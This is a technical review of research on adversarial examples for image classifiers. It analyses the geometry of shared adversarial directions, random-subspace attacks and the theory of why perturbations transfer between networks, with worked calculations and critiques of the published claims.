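Liu and Canu (2025), in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, learn the shared directions with a greedy algorithm instead of extracting them from stacked gradients. Their model expresses each perturbation as a weighted sum of these directions followed by a nonlinear projection. Because of the projection, the possible perturbations need not form a flat subspace, even though they all use the same fixed directions.

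They report that such a space exists for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and that a space learned on one network is "model-agnostic". They also report that the space learned on a normally trained network is a subset of the one learned on a robust network. They take this to mean that the data distribution, rather than any particular network, is the underlying cause of adversarial examples.

The subset result need not conflict with robustness, because a robust network may be vulnerable along the same directions as a normal one but only to longer perturbations. The adversarially trained networks in the per-image searches, for example, needed larger budgets. How strongly the result is evidence about the cause depends on the sizes of the two spaces. A large enough space would contain the normal network's directions whatever their origin, so the natural comparison is with a random space of the same dimension.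 Networks trained on the same images also usually share training methods and architectural features such as convolution, which could produce common directions too. The data explanation is plausible, but agreement between networks can't establish it unless the experiment also varies the data.

### When shared directions are certain to exist

For simple classifiers, the training data alone can guarantee a shared direction. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved this first for linear classifiers that separate two classes of training points without error. Label the classes y = +1 and y = −1. The shared direction comes from the max-margin classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training points. Standard theory gives its weight vector as

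w* = α₁y₁x₁ + … + α_N y_N x_N,

where no α is negative and the sum of all the αᵢyᵢ is zero. Now take any other linear classifier, with weights w and offset b, that also gets every training point right. Its inner product with w* is

w·w* = α₁y₁(w·x₁ + b) + … + α_N y_N(w·x_N + b).

The offset makes no difference because the αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. Each yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is positive because the classifier labels xᵢ correctly, so the sum is positive too. Moving a +1 point along −w* therefore lowers its score at a steady rate until the label changes, and moving a −1 point along w* raises its score until the label changes. Movement along this one line can change the label of every training point, for every classifier that separates them.

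Charles and colleagues' definition of an adversarial direction doesn't limit how far a point may have to move along it. They claim that a single perturbation length is enough for all such classifiers and all the training points, but this doesn't follow from their theorems. For example, suppose the +1 points are (1, 0) and (1, 5) and the −1 point is (−1, 0), so that w* is (1, 0). A classifier with weights of about (0.1, 0.995) and no offset separates the classes, but the point (1, 5) has to move about 51 units along −w* before its label changes. With weights of about (0.01, 1), it has to move about 501 units.

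A second theorem drops the requirement that both classifiers see the same data and make no errors. It covers two linear classifiers trained on independent samples of n points each, under these assumptions:

- the data points and the weight vectors have bounded length;
- the training processes are independent of each other;
- each classifier is correct by a margin of at least 1 on all but a fraction ρ of its own sample.

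When n is large, a single direction is then, with high probability, adversarial for both classifiers on at least a fraction of about 1 − 2ρ of each sample. If ρ is 5%, that fraction is roughly 90%.

The neural-network version covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and non-negative output weights, which assign the label +1 when the output exceeds a positive threshold. For these networks, the region labelled −1 is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose v is the vector from a training point in the −1 class to one in the +1 class. If another image in the −1 region could move along v forever without leaving it, the region would, by convexity, also contain the parallel path from the chosen −1 point. This is impossible because that path passes through the +1 point, which the network labels correctly. Every image that the network correctly labels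 −1 must therefore eventually change label along v. The argument does not cover images labelled +1.

The theorem gives a shared direction for every pair of oppositely labelled training points. For N training points in general position, these directions span N − 1 dimensions, or the whole input space if N is large enough. But an attacker who moves far enough along v may be adding a large part of a different image. Without a limit on perturbation size, a high-dimensional shared space can therefore exist for reasons that have little to do with small perturbations.

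Charles and colleagues limited the perturbations in their experiments to between 0.01 and 0.4 per pixel. They trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear classifiers, each on 10,000 random MNIST images. Perturbations computed on one network often fooled other networks, and they fooled linear classifiers much more often than random noise did. Perturbations computed on linear classifiers fooled networks only slightly more often than noise did. This difference is consistent with the theory, because the directions it guarantees for the ReLU networks also work on linear classifiers, while w* need not work on the networks.

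### Why shared dimensions and per-image counts differ

A per-image count like that of Tramèr and colleagues can be much larger or much smaller than the number of shared directions. At a budget of 2,000 and a boundary distance of 50, a flat boundary would allow 1,600 orthogonal perturbations around each image, far more than the 100 shared directions used for CaffeNet. Conversely, suppose 100 images each face a flat boundary, and the normals to these boundaries are mutually perpendicular. If the budget is only slightly larger than the boundary distance, each image has a count of one, but the data set needs 100 directions.

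The criteria for counting also differ. A per-image count includes only directions that fooled the network. In a decomposition, the researcher chooses how many vectors to keep, and a vector can rank highly without fooling the network on any image by itself. Stacking the per-image perturbations wouldn't remove the difference, because the arbitrary sideways components of GAAS perturbations would add dimensions that come from how the perturbations were constructed rather than from the network.

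A more comparable number would be how many orthogonal perturbations of a fixed maximum size can each fool a network on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues came close to measuring this for GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. They obtained five universal perturbations by shuffling the training images, and no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1. In a separate experiment, they retrained the VGG-F network on images altered with ten universal perturbations, then computed a new one. It fooled the retrained network on 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% for a perturbation computed before retraining. After a second round of retraining, with ten new perturbations, the rate was 80.0%. Either the network had many more shared directions than the first ten, or retraining kept creating new ones.

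## How large a random subspace must be to contain an adversarial perturbation

Any subspace with enough dimensions contains adversarial perturbations, even if it wasn't chosen to contain them. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) built a subspace from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at random positions and sizes across a photograph. The subspace had about one dimension for every 228 in the input, and it contained a combination of these words that was too faint to see but changed the network's label to "Pineapple".

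Finding adversarial perturbations in a chosen subspace therefore means little unless they are smaller or more common than in a random subspace of the same dimension. Johnson and Rim made this kind of comparison by deleting seven random directions as a control for their own seven.

### How much of the gradient a random subspace contains

Let w be the gradient scaled to length 1, in an input space with d dimensions. We pick k perpendicular axes at random to span the subspace, then add d − k more to complete the coordinate system. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of w's d coordinates add up to 1. No axis is favoured, so each square is 1/d on average, and the squares of the k coordinates in the subspace add up to k/d on average. The projection of w onto the subspace is therefore about √(k/d) long.

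The attacker's best choice, to first order, is to move along this projection. A perturbation of length ε then brings the image ε√(k/d) closer to a flat boundary, so reaching a boundary at distance D takes a budget of

ε = D√(d/k).

On MNIST, a random 49-dimensional subspace contains a quarter of the gradient's length (7/28), so the attacker needs four times the usual budget.

Individual subspaces vary only slightly around this average when k is large. Fawzi and colleagues proved bounds on this variation for linear classifiers with any number of classes. For a 1,000-class classifier and a random subspace with 1% of ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions, the factor is between 9.2 and 10.9 with a probability of about 90%, by their formula. The range is much wider for a single random direction, which may be almost perpendicular to the gradient.

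Curvature could make this calculation inaccurate. In a 1% subspace, the perturbation is ten times as long as the boundary distance and runs nearly parallel to the boundary, so even slight curvature matters. The proof for curved boundaries requires them to be very flat, with room for a ball of radius at least 500D to fit against both sides of the boundary at every point. Real boundaries probably violate this condition in some directions, given how easily Paiton and colleagues found nearby perpendicular perturbations. The result may still hold, because a random subspace mostly avoids any small set of sharply curved directions and the proof's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

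The formula works well on trained networks. For each of 1,000 images per network, Fawzi and colleagues searched random subspaces for the shortest successful perturbation. In subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, the formula predicts a perturbation 10 times as long as the shortest one in the full space. The measured average was 10.4 times for two ImageNet networks, 10.5 for an MNIST network and 11 for a CIFAR-10 network. The MNIST results varied most from image to image, as expected with subspaces of only about eight dimensions.

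### From distances to fooling rates

Dohmatob and colleagues used the same geometry to calculate what share of images an attacker can fool. Their Proposition 1 concerns a linear classifier that labels x positive when x·w is greater than b, so that x·w − b is the distance from a positive image to the boundary. For a random k-dimensional subspace, and any t between 0 and √(k/d), the attacker can change the label of at least this share of positive images:

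P(x·w − b ≤ (√(k/d) − t)·ε).

This holds with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²d/2) over the choice of subspace, where t is a margin that allows for an unlucky choice. If t is half of √(k/d), the probability that it fails is at most 2exp(−k/8), which is about 6% for k = 28, regardless of image size.

In their example, each input's entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the boundary passes through the centre (b = 0). The attacker gets a random subspace of k = √d dimensions and a budget of d^(1/4). The perturbation moves each input towards the boundary by the budget times √(k/d), which equals 1 here. About 68% of positive inputs lie within that distance, so the attacker fools the classifier on at least that share. For inputs the size of an ImageNet photograph, the subspace has 388 dimensions and the budget is 19.7, about 5% of a typical input's length.

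The 68% figure is for t = 0. With t at half of √(k/d), the guaranteed movement is only 0.5 and the guaranteed share is 38%, but 68% is the better estimate because the projection rarely falls that far short. These inputs are pure noise and the classifier has no gap between its classes, so 68% isn't an estimate for photographs.

For a non-linear classifier, the gradient at the image predicts the effect of a perturbation only if it doesn't change too much along the way. Suppose that it changes by at most L times the distance moved, that its length is at least β, and that the subspace contains at least a fraction α of it. Moving a distance s along the projected gradient then lowers the classifier's score for the positive class by at least

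sαβ − Ls²/2.

This guaranteed drop stops growing at s = αβ/L. By Theorem 3, curvature reduces the attacker's range by at most a factor of two for budgets ε up to that point, so the perturbation still pushes every image across the decision boundary if its distance to the boundary, estimated from the gradient, is at most αε/2. For a random subspace, α is about √(k/d). A subspace spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the gradient covariance matrix can have a much larger α with the same number of dimensions.

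The guarantee weakens quickly as the subspace shrinks, because a smaller α reduces both the usable budget and the progress made per unit of budget. The theorem covers distances up to α²β/(2L), a limit proportional to k/d for a random subspace. With 1% of the dimensions, the limit is a hundredth of its value for an unrestricted attack. The flatness condition of Fawzi and colleagues tightens in the same proportion.

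ReLU networks don't meet the smoothness condition, because their gradients jump between linear regions. The other version of the theory limits the gradient's total change within the perturbation budget. It can guarantee an adversarial perturbation in a random subspace with 1% of the input dimensions only if that change is less than a tenth of the gradient's length.

A subspace attack can fail for some shapes of the region with the wrong label. If the region is a ball, for example, a small subspace can miss it entirely, and a larger budget doesn't help. Dohmatob and colleagues found no sign of this failure when they ran many-step attacks in random subspaces on trained networks, including a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and an adversarially trained MNIST network. As in their eigenvector experiments, the fooling rates stayed above the calculated minimum.

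### Attacks on random sets of pixels

Godfrey and colleagues tested the relationship at a larger scale and for other norms in *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example*. They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they drew a new random subspace and ran a 16-step gradient attack inside it. For most of the subspaces, they chose pixel values at random and let the attack change only those. For MNIST with an ℓ2 budget, they also drew subspaces at random from all possible orientations and got similar results.

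They plotted the attack's success against the budget for each subspace dimension. The curves nearly coincided once they multiplied the budget by the right power of the subspace's share of the dimensions. Success under an ℓp budget depends on

ε·(dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

V is the subspace and X is the whole input space. An ℓ2 budget has q = 2, which gives the earlier square root. An ℓ∞ budget has q = 1, so success depends on the budget multiplied by V's share of the dimensions of X.

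A linear classifier explains the difference. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the sign attack's effect is proportional to the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and a random 1% of the pixels contributes about 1% of that sum. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker with fewer pixels can change each of them more, which recovers part of the loss. For ImageNet, the budget has to grow as follows:

| Share of dimensions | Number of dimensions | Increase in ℓ2 budget | Increase in ℓ∞ budget |
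|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37,632 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 15,053 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 1,505 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 151 | 32 times | 1,000 times |

A hundredfold increase is often impossible. If the full attack needs a change of 3 brightness levels, an attacker who can change only 1% of the pixels would need 300, but a pixel has only 256 levels.

The ℓ∞ column applies only to random sets of pixels. A randomly oriented subspace contains patterns spread over the whole image, so the attacker can still use every pixel. A rough calculation, which assumes the gradient's entries are normally distributed, gives an increase of between about 8 and 36 times for a 1% subspace.

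The formula only partly fits the results for ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. For these budgets 1/q is zero, so the formula predicts that the size of the subspace doesn't matter. The measured curves converged when the attacker controlled a large share of the pixels, but not when the share was small. The best linear attack under an ℓ1 limit spends the whole budget on the pixel with the largest gradient entry, and a small random set probably leaves that pixel out. Godfrey and colleagues tried a correction based on the expected largest entry in a random sample, which helped for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for larger ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack's success fell at the largest budgets, so the attack may also have been weak in this setting.

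### A query attack that changes few coordinates

Dohmatob and colleagues motivate their theory with a 2019 attack. They report that it changes as few as 1,665 of about 150,000 coordinates, chosen at random, and succeeds in over 98.6% of cases. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack for settings where the attacker sees only the model's confidence scores. The attack picks one colour value of one pixel at random and raises it by 0.2. If the probability of the correct class doesn't fall, it tries lowering the value by 0.2 instead. If neither change lowers the probability, it leaves the value as it was. It repeats this with other values and stops when the label changes.

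The figure of 1,665 may be the number of queries, not coordinates. Guo and colleagues report a median of 944 queries, with a long tail that would raise the average, and between 1.4 and 1.5 queries per update. They also did not limit the attack to a fixed set of 1,665 coordinates, since it could continue for up to 10,000 steps on a difficult image.

Even taken at face value, the figure doesn't require a special subspace. With pixel values between 0 and 1, and gradient entries that follow a bell curve, 1,665 well-chosen steps of 0.2 move an image about 0.7 towards a flat boundary. The typical boundary distance implied by the CaffeNet results, converted to the same scale, is only about 0.2. (The networks differ, so this is only a rough comparison.)

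One subspace in the same paper did better than the random baseline. When Guo and colleagues used smooth, low-frequency wave patterns instead of single pixels, the median number of queries fell from 944 to 582. On one ImageNet photograph, adding or subtracting the pattern lowered the correct class's probability for 98% of low-frequency patterns, compared with 73% of single pixels. But the restriction to low frequencies hurt some attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label. The low-frequency version still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version eventually succeeded on all of them.

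### Subspaces where perturbations have no effect

At the other extreme are subspaces in which no perturbation changes the output, however large it is. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, call these perturbations harmless. If a network's first layer multiplies the image by a matrix A, a perturbation δ is harmless whenever Aδ = 0, because every later layer then receives the same values as before. With n inputs and m outputs, the harmless subspace has dimension

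n − rank(A),

which is at least n − m. A fully connected layer that takes the 784 values of an MNIST image and has 300 outputs therefore ignores at least 484 dimensions. Later layers can add to the harmless set. A ReLU, for instance, gives the same output for all negative inputs, although which perturbations this makes harmless depends on the image.

Many convolutional networks have no harmless subspace in the first layer, because that layer has more outputs than inputs. For example, a layer with 64 filters that keeps a CIFAR-10 image at full size turns 3,072 values into 65,536. To test the formula on networks such as ResNet-50 and VGG-16, Chen and colleagues reduced the number of outputs by moving the filters in larger steps. Where no harmless direction existed, they calculated the least harmful one. On a ResNet-50, at the largest size tested, perturbations in that direction changed the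 outputs by about 0.01 on average, compared with 5.0 for random noise and 11.3 for an adversarial attack.

Harmless and adversarial dimensions can overlap. A linear classifier with two classes has a single output, so 783 of the 784 input dimensions on MNIST are harmless. If the perturbation budget is five times the distance to the decision boundary, GAAS still finds 25 orthogonal adversarial perturbations. Each combines a short step along the gradient with a long harmless step perpendicular to it. The 25-dimensional subspace they span contains 24 harmless dimensions.

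### A count of 25 beside a random subspace of 31 dimensions

For a flat boundary and an ℓ2 budget, the GAAS count and the size of a random subspace are two expressions of the same ratio. GAAS finds N = (ε/D)² directions. An attacker in a random subspace needs k = d(D/ε)² dimensions to reach the boundary with the same budget. Multiplying the two gives

N × k = d.

On MNIST, a count of 25 corresponds to a random subspace of about 31 dimensions. So if the count is in the tens, most random subspaces with a few dozen dimensions also contain an adversarial perturbation within the budget. This relation doesn't apply to greedy counts.

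A subspace is special if it works with far fewer dimensions than d/N, or if it passes a test that a random one would fail. For CaffeNet, the budget of 2,000 was about 40 times the typical boundary distance. At that ratio, an attacker who can choose the best perturbation needs only about 94 random dimensions, so finding adversarial perturbations in the span of 100 singular vectors would be unremarkable. The 38% fooling rate of random vectors from that span is better evidence that it is special, because random vectors from a random 100-dimensional subspace would do no better than the 10% rate for vectors from the whole space.

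The relation also suggests a way to investigate the unexplained MNIST count of 44. If that count reflects the typical distance to a flat boundary, random subspaces of about 18 dimensions should be large enough to contain an adversarial perturbation at a budget of 5. The average measured distance of 1.64 implies about 84 dimensions instead. Attacking the same network in random subspaces of both sizes would show which figure better describes a typical image.

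## Why more adversarial directions should make transfer more likely

Tramèr and colleagues counted orthogonal perturbations because they expected the count to help explain transfer. They argued that two models' adversarial subspaces are more likely to intersect if they have more dimensions, and a perturbation in the intersection fools both models. They offered this as an intuition, without proof. Cox and Bunzel repeat it in their argument about the limits of testing.

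The argument that more adversarial directions make transfer more likely fails for linear subspaces in random positions, because 25 or 44 dimensions are far too few for them to intersect. It works for cones around the two models' gradients, but about three dimensions are already enough there.

### Random subspaces rarely have enough dimensions to meet

Two random subspaces of d-dimensional space, with k₁ and k₂ dimensions, share k₁ + k₂ − d dimensions if that number is positive. For example, two different planes through the origin of three-dimensional space share a line, because 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If the number is not positive, as with two different lines through the origin, the subspaces share only the zero vector, which is no use to an attacker.

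On MNIST, the input dimension d is 784. GAAS found an average of 44 directions for the fully connected source network, so if the target had just as many, the total would be only 88. Two random subspaces of equal size would each need at least 393 dimensions to share a line. Below that size, the probability that they share one stays at zero as dimensions are added.

A perturbation close to both models' adversarial subspaces might fool both models even if the subspaces don't intersect. However, the closest directions in two random 44-dimensional subspaces are typically still about 60 degrees apart.

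Trained networks don't have randomly placed subspaces, because they learn from the same or similar images. If their subspaces intersect for that reason, then what the networks have in common explains transfer, rather than the number of dimensions in each subspace.

### The statistical dimension of a cone

The directions that fool a model form a cone, and cones can intersect much more easily than subspaces. *Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) works out when a randomly rotated cone shares a ray (a half-line starting at the tip) with a fixed one. The paper studies optimisation problems, such as recovering a signal from incomplete measurements, but the geometry is the same.

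Their answer depends on a cone's statistical dimension. Take a random vector g whose d entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Find the point of the cone C that is closest to g, and call it Π(g). The statistical dimension is the average squared length of that point:

δ(C) = E‖Π(g)‖².

For a k-dimensional subspace, the closest point keeps k independent normal coordinates, each with an average square of 1, so δ is k. For a cone, δ need not be a whole number.

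A simple example is the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive or zero. A quarter of the time, g is in this cone, and its average squared length is 2. Half the time, exactly one coordinate of g is negative, so the closest point in the cone keeps only the other coordinate, and its average squared length is 1. The rest of the time, both coordinates are negative and the closest point is the tip, which has length 0. The overall average is 1, so this cone counts as one-dimensional even though it contains two perpendicular directions.

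The theorem concerns two convex cones, C and K, one of them rotated at random. With probability at least 1 − η, they share a ray if

δ(C) + δ(K) ≥ d + a√d, where a = √(8 log(4/η)).

If the statistical dimensions of the two cones add up to at most d − a√d, the probability that the cones share a ray is at most η. For MNIST and η = 1%, a√d is about 194, so the cones almost certainly share a ray if the sum is above 978 and almost certainly don't if it is below 590.

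### Cones around two unrelated gradients

For a circular cone whose edge is at an angle α from its axis, Amelunxen and colleagues show that δ is within about 1 of d sin²α. With a flat boundary at distance D and a budget of ε, the cosine of α is D/ε. The GAAS count is N = (ε/D)², ignoring rounding, so

δ ≈ d(1 − 1/N).

An MNIST cone with a count of 25 therefore has a statistical dimension of about 752. The two numbers describe the same cone. The first is the number of perpendicular directions that fit inside it, and the second is the dimension of a subspace that would be equally hard for a random cone to avoid. (The formula also agrees with the √(k/d) law for random subspaces. A subspace needs about 784 − 752, or 32, dimensions to meet this cone, close to the 31 that the law gives.)

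Two cones of this kind have a combined statistical dimension above 784 once N exceeds 2. The sum is about 1,045 at N = 3, which is enough for the 99% guarantee, and about 1,500 at N = 25.

Elementary geometry gives the same threshold for two circular cones, which share a ray if the angle between their axes is at most 2α. Random gradients in 784 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so α has to be at least about 45 degrees for the cones to share a ray, and at 45 degrees N is exactly 2. The theorem is more useful for cones of other shapes.

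Under these assumptions, the 2017 claim is correct but explains little. The probability of an intersection rises from near zero to near one around a count of two, and higher counts barely increase it. The source networks in the two MNIST pairs had average counts of 44 and 15, both far above two, so the existence of an intersection can't explain why 56% of the directions transferred in one pair and 15% in the other.

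### How many orthogonal perturbations can fool both models

A calculation for two flat boundaries shows how large the intersection is. It is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose both boundaries are at distance D from the image, and let u and v be unit vectors along the two gradients, so that u·v is the gradient cosine c. A perturbation r fools both models if

r·u ≥ D and r·v ≥ D.

Adding the two conditions gives r·(u + v) ≥ 2D. The vector u + v points midway between the gradients, and its squared length is 2 + 2c. Take k orthogonal perturbations of length ε that all meet the condition. By Pythagoras's theorem, as in the proof of Lemma 1, their squared projections can't add up to more than the squared length of u + v:

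2 + 2c ≥ k(2D/ε)².

Rearranging this gives

k ≤ (ε/D)²(1 + c)/2.

The GAAS construction reaches this limit when it is built around u + v instead of u and every sideways component is perpendicular to both gradients. Each perturbation then moves the image equally far towards both boundaries.

An attacker who knows only the source model has to build the set around u. In a set of k, each perturbation moves the image ε/√k towards the source's boundary but, on average, only c times as far towards the target's. To reach the target's boundary, cε/√k must be at least D, so the set can have at most about

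c²(ε/D)²

members. This ignores the chance effect of the sideways components, which shift the image towards or away from the target's boundary by an amount of order ε/√d.

For ε/D = 5, each model alone has 25 orthogonal adversarial perturbations, and the two formulas give:

| Gradient cosine c | Largest set that fools both models | Largest set built around the source gradient that fools both |
|---|---|---|
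| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 0 |
| 0 | 12 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 6 | 0 |

The number of orthogonal perturbations the models share is proportional to the number each has alone, so a higher single-model count means more shared directions. The proportion is (1 + c)/2, where c is the cosine of the angle between the models' gradients. Even when the gradients are perpendicular, the models share about half as many perturbations as each has alone.

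### Shared directions that a source-only attack misses

The gap between the last two columns of the table can affect an experiment's result. Suppose c is 0.5 and the experimenter chooses the set size by counting successes on the source model, as Tramèr and colleagues did. This gives 25 perturbations, each of which only just reaches the source's boundary and goes about halfway to the target's. On MNIST, the sideways components typically add or subtract only about 0.15 of the boundary distance, so almost none of the 25 transfer. The experimenter would report that the models share no directions, although they share 18.

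The table's limit of six perturbations ignores the sideways shifts. On MNIST, these shifts make about half of a six-member set miss the target's boundary. With five perturbations, a larger share would fool the target, about four on average. On inputs the size of an ImageNet photograph, the shifts are about 14 times smaller, and nearly all six perturbations would succeed.

At c = 0.5, only about one in a thousand random samples from the source's adversarial cone would also fool the target. In 784 dimensions, nearly all of a cone's directions lie close to its edge, so a random sample usually barely crosses the source's boundary.

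The 2017 count of 2.24 shared directions for the convolutional pair may be far too low. If the two models' boundaries were flat and equally distant from the image, and the cosine between their gradients were zero or more, a typical image would have at least seven shared directions.

Charles and colleagues give an extreme example with two linear classifiers. Moving a point straight towards either classifier's boundary never changes the label the other assigns, yet their theorem guarantees a third direction that changes both labels. This corresponds to the last two rows of the table, where no budget is large enough for the source's own gradient to change the target's label.

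Tramèr and colleagues produced a similar case in an experiment. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and perturbations of length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in every image to have opposite signs in a 3 and matching signs in a 7. The quadratic classifier could use this pattern, but the linear one couldn't. After retraining, small perturbations still fooled each classifier but no longer transferred. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both, much as the construction above combines the two gradients.

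Whether an ordinary attack transfers depends heavily on how closely the models' gradients align. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports a similar pattern for internal features. It studied models that store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. Correlations in the training data affected how similarly separately trained models arranged their features. The transfer rate was 98% for the most similar arrangements, 33% for an intermediate case and 5% for the least similar.

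### Is the count a separate cause of transfer?

One way a high count helps an attacker who has only the source model is by lowering the gradient cosine needed for transfer. A full step of length ε along the source gradient moves the image cε towards the target's boundary, where c is the cosine between the source and target gradients. If the boundary is at distance D, the step transfers when c is at least D/ε, which is 1/√N for a count of N. The cosine has to be at least 0.2 for a count of 25, and at least 0.1 for a count of 100.

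But for a flat boundary, N is determined by ε/D. A large budget or a nearby boundary gives a high count and also lets the gradient step go far enough past the boundary to fool the second model. The count and the transfer rate then rise together because both depend on ε/D. Cox and Bunzel also cite Demontis and colleagues, who explain transfer without using a dimension. In their account, transfer depends on the size of the target's gradients, the alignment between the two models' gradients and the variability of the loss that the attacker optimises.

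The flat model predicts that a larger budget improves transfer whenever c is positive, but experiments don't always show this. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) computed universal perturbations that pushed 20 images of one class towards a chosen second class. A larger budget made the attack stronger on the source classifier but didn't improve transfer. One possible reason is that a many-step attack can use the extra budget to exploit peculiarities of the source model. The attack also had to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any error.

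A rise in transfer with the perturbation budget isn't sufficient evidence that the adversarial cones overlap more. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a perturbation with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 may damage the image enough to lower many models' accuracy, even if the models share no sensitive directions.

### When the boundaries are at different distances

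When the two distances differ, let L be the length of the shortest perturbation that fools both models. For flat boundaries, the largest shared set has (ε/L)² members, rounded down, which is the single-model formula with L in place of D.

Suppose the source's boundary is at distance 1, the target's is at 1.5 and the gradient cosine c is 0.5. A budget of 5 then allows 10 shared perturbations, compared with 18 if both boundaries were at distance 1. The limit for a set built around the source gradient falls from 6 to 2. If the target's boundary is at 0.5 instead, both limits rise to 25, because moving 1 along the source gradient also moves the image 0.5 towards the target's boundary. A moderate gradient cosine therefore doesn't reduce the number of shared perturbations if the target is sufficiently less robust than the source.

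For a source-only attack, the distance that matters is how far the image must move along the source's gradient to reach the target's boundary. For the MNIST network with an average boundary distance of 1.64, Tramèr and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.32 to a second network's boundary along the same line. If the target's boundary is the further one, it lies at about 1.96. A budget of 5 then allows a source-built set of six, compared with nine for the source alone. For an adversarially trained target, the gap was 0.63 and the limit is four. (The published gaps are absolute values, so for some images the target's boundary may be nearer than the source's.)

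A single gradient step of length 5 goes well past all these boundaries, which is how Tramèr and colleagues explain its frequent transfer.

### Principal angles between subspaces

Researchers use principal angles to measure how nearly two subspaces coincide. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The number of zero angles is the number of dimensions the subspaces share. For example, two planes that meet at 60 degrees in three-dimensional space share a line, so their principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees.

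The overlap between two subspaces, Ω, is the average squared cosine of the angles between them. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the two planes, it is (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625. For two random k-dimensional subspaces, it is about k/d.

This measure would compare two GAAS sets poorly because their sideways components are arbitrary. Even two sets built around the same gradient can span very different subspaces. With 25 directions each on MNIST and random sideways components, the overlap would be about 0.07 for two identical networks and 0.03 for networks with perpendicular gradients. Principal angles are more informative for subspaces that depend only on the model.

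### A bound on the overlap of Fisher subspaces

One such subspace comes from the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive a classifier's predictions are to small changes in the image. Let pᵢ be the probability that the classifier gives to class i, and gᵢ the gradient of log pᵢ. For C classes, the matrix is

F = p₁g₁g₁ᵀ + … + p_C g_C g_Cᵀ.

For a small perturbation r, rᵀFr is the average squared change in the log probabilities, weighted by the probabilities. The eigenvectors of F with the k largest eigenvalues point in the k most sensitive directions, which span the Fisher subspace.

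The dimension of the subspace given by F isn't comparable with a GAAS count. With C classes, F has at most C − 1 non-zero eigenvalues because the class probabilities add up to 1, so the limit for MNIST is nine. With two classes, only the line along the gradient remains, and the overlap Ω between two models is c².

*Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on this overlap. It is a revision of *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Inverse Knowledge Distillation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the attack without the bound.

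The proof assumes that both models resemble some ideal reference predictor for the task. For each model, these quantities limit the difference:

- ε_p is the largest difference from the reference in any class probability.
- ε_J is the largest difference in the Jacobian, the matrix of how each class probability responds to each pixel.
- M is an upper limit on the size of the Jacobians.
- ν is a lower limit on every class probability.

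The model's Fisher matrix then differs from the reference's by at most

ξ = 2Mε_J/ν + M²ε_p/ν².

A second assumption concerns the eigengap, Δ, which is the difference between the reference matrix's eigenvalues number k and k + 1. If the gap is small, a slight change to the matrix can replace one of the k leading directions with another. Wu and colleagues require ξ to be less than half of Δ. A standard theorem about eigenvectors then limits how far each model's subspace can rotate away from the reference. If ξ is the same for both models, the result is

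Ω ≥ 1 − (2ξ/(Δ − ξ))².

When ξ is a tenth of the eigengap, the overlap is at least 95%. The guarantee falls to 56% when ξ is a quarter of the eigengap, and there is no guarantee when ξ is a third.

These conditions are very strict for a classifier with many classes. The eigengap can't exceed M²/ν, so the requirement on ξ implies that ε_p is less than ν/2. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, the smallest probability is at most 0.001, so each model's probability for every class must be within 0.0005 of the reference. If one model gives the correct class a probability of 90% and another gives it 91%, they can't both qualify.

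The Jacobians must also differ by at most a quarter of the size of the reference Jacobian. Researchers have found ImageNet models with nearly perpendicular gradients, which would probably violate this condition. The theorem's assumptions come close to including the similarity it's meant to explain.

Wu and colleagues measured attack success on 1,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, but they report no measured value of Ω for any pair of networks. They added a term to the attack's loss that pushes the source model's prediction away from its prediction on the original image. This raised the average success rate on other models in 33 of 36 combinations of advanced attack and source model, by up to 10.5 percentage points. A higher success rate doesn't establish that the Fisher subspaces overlap.

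Even complete overlap wouldn't guarantee transfer, because two directions in the same subspace can be perpendicular or opposite. Wu and colleagues therefore also require the source's perturbation and the target's gradient to point in similar directions within the shared subspace. They are less likely to align closely by chance when that subspace is larger. The cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.33 in nine shared dimensions, but only 0.1 in a hundred.

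### Curved boundaries

Wu and colleagues also give a condition for transfer that allows for curvature. It has the same form as the guarantee that Dohmatob and colleagues proved for attacks within a subspace, but it uses the cosine between the source's perturbation and the target's gradient instead of the fraction of the gradient that the subspace contains. The guaranteed progress towards the target's boundary again has a maximum, which is proportional to the square of the cosine. If this maximum is too small to change the label, a larger budget doesn't help. This is a worst case, since a boundary can also bend towards the image.

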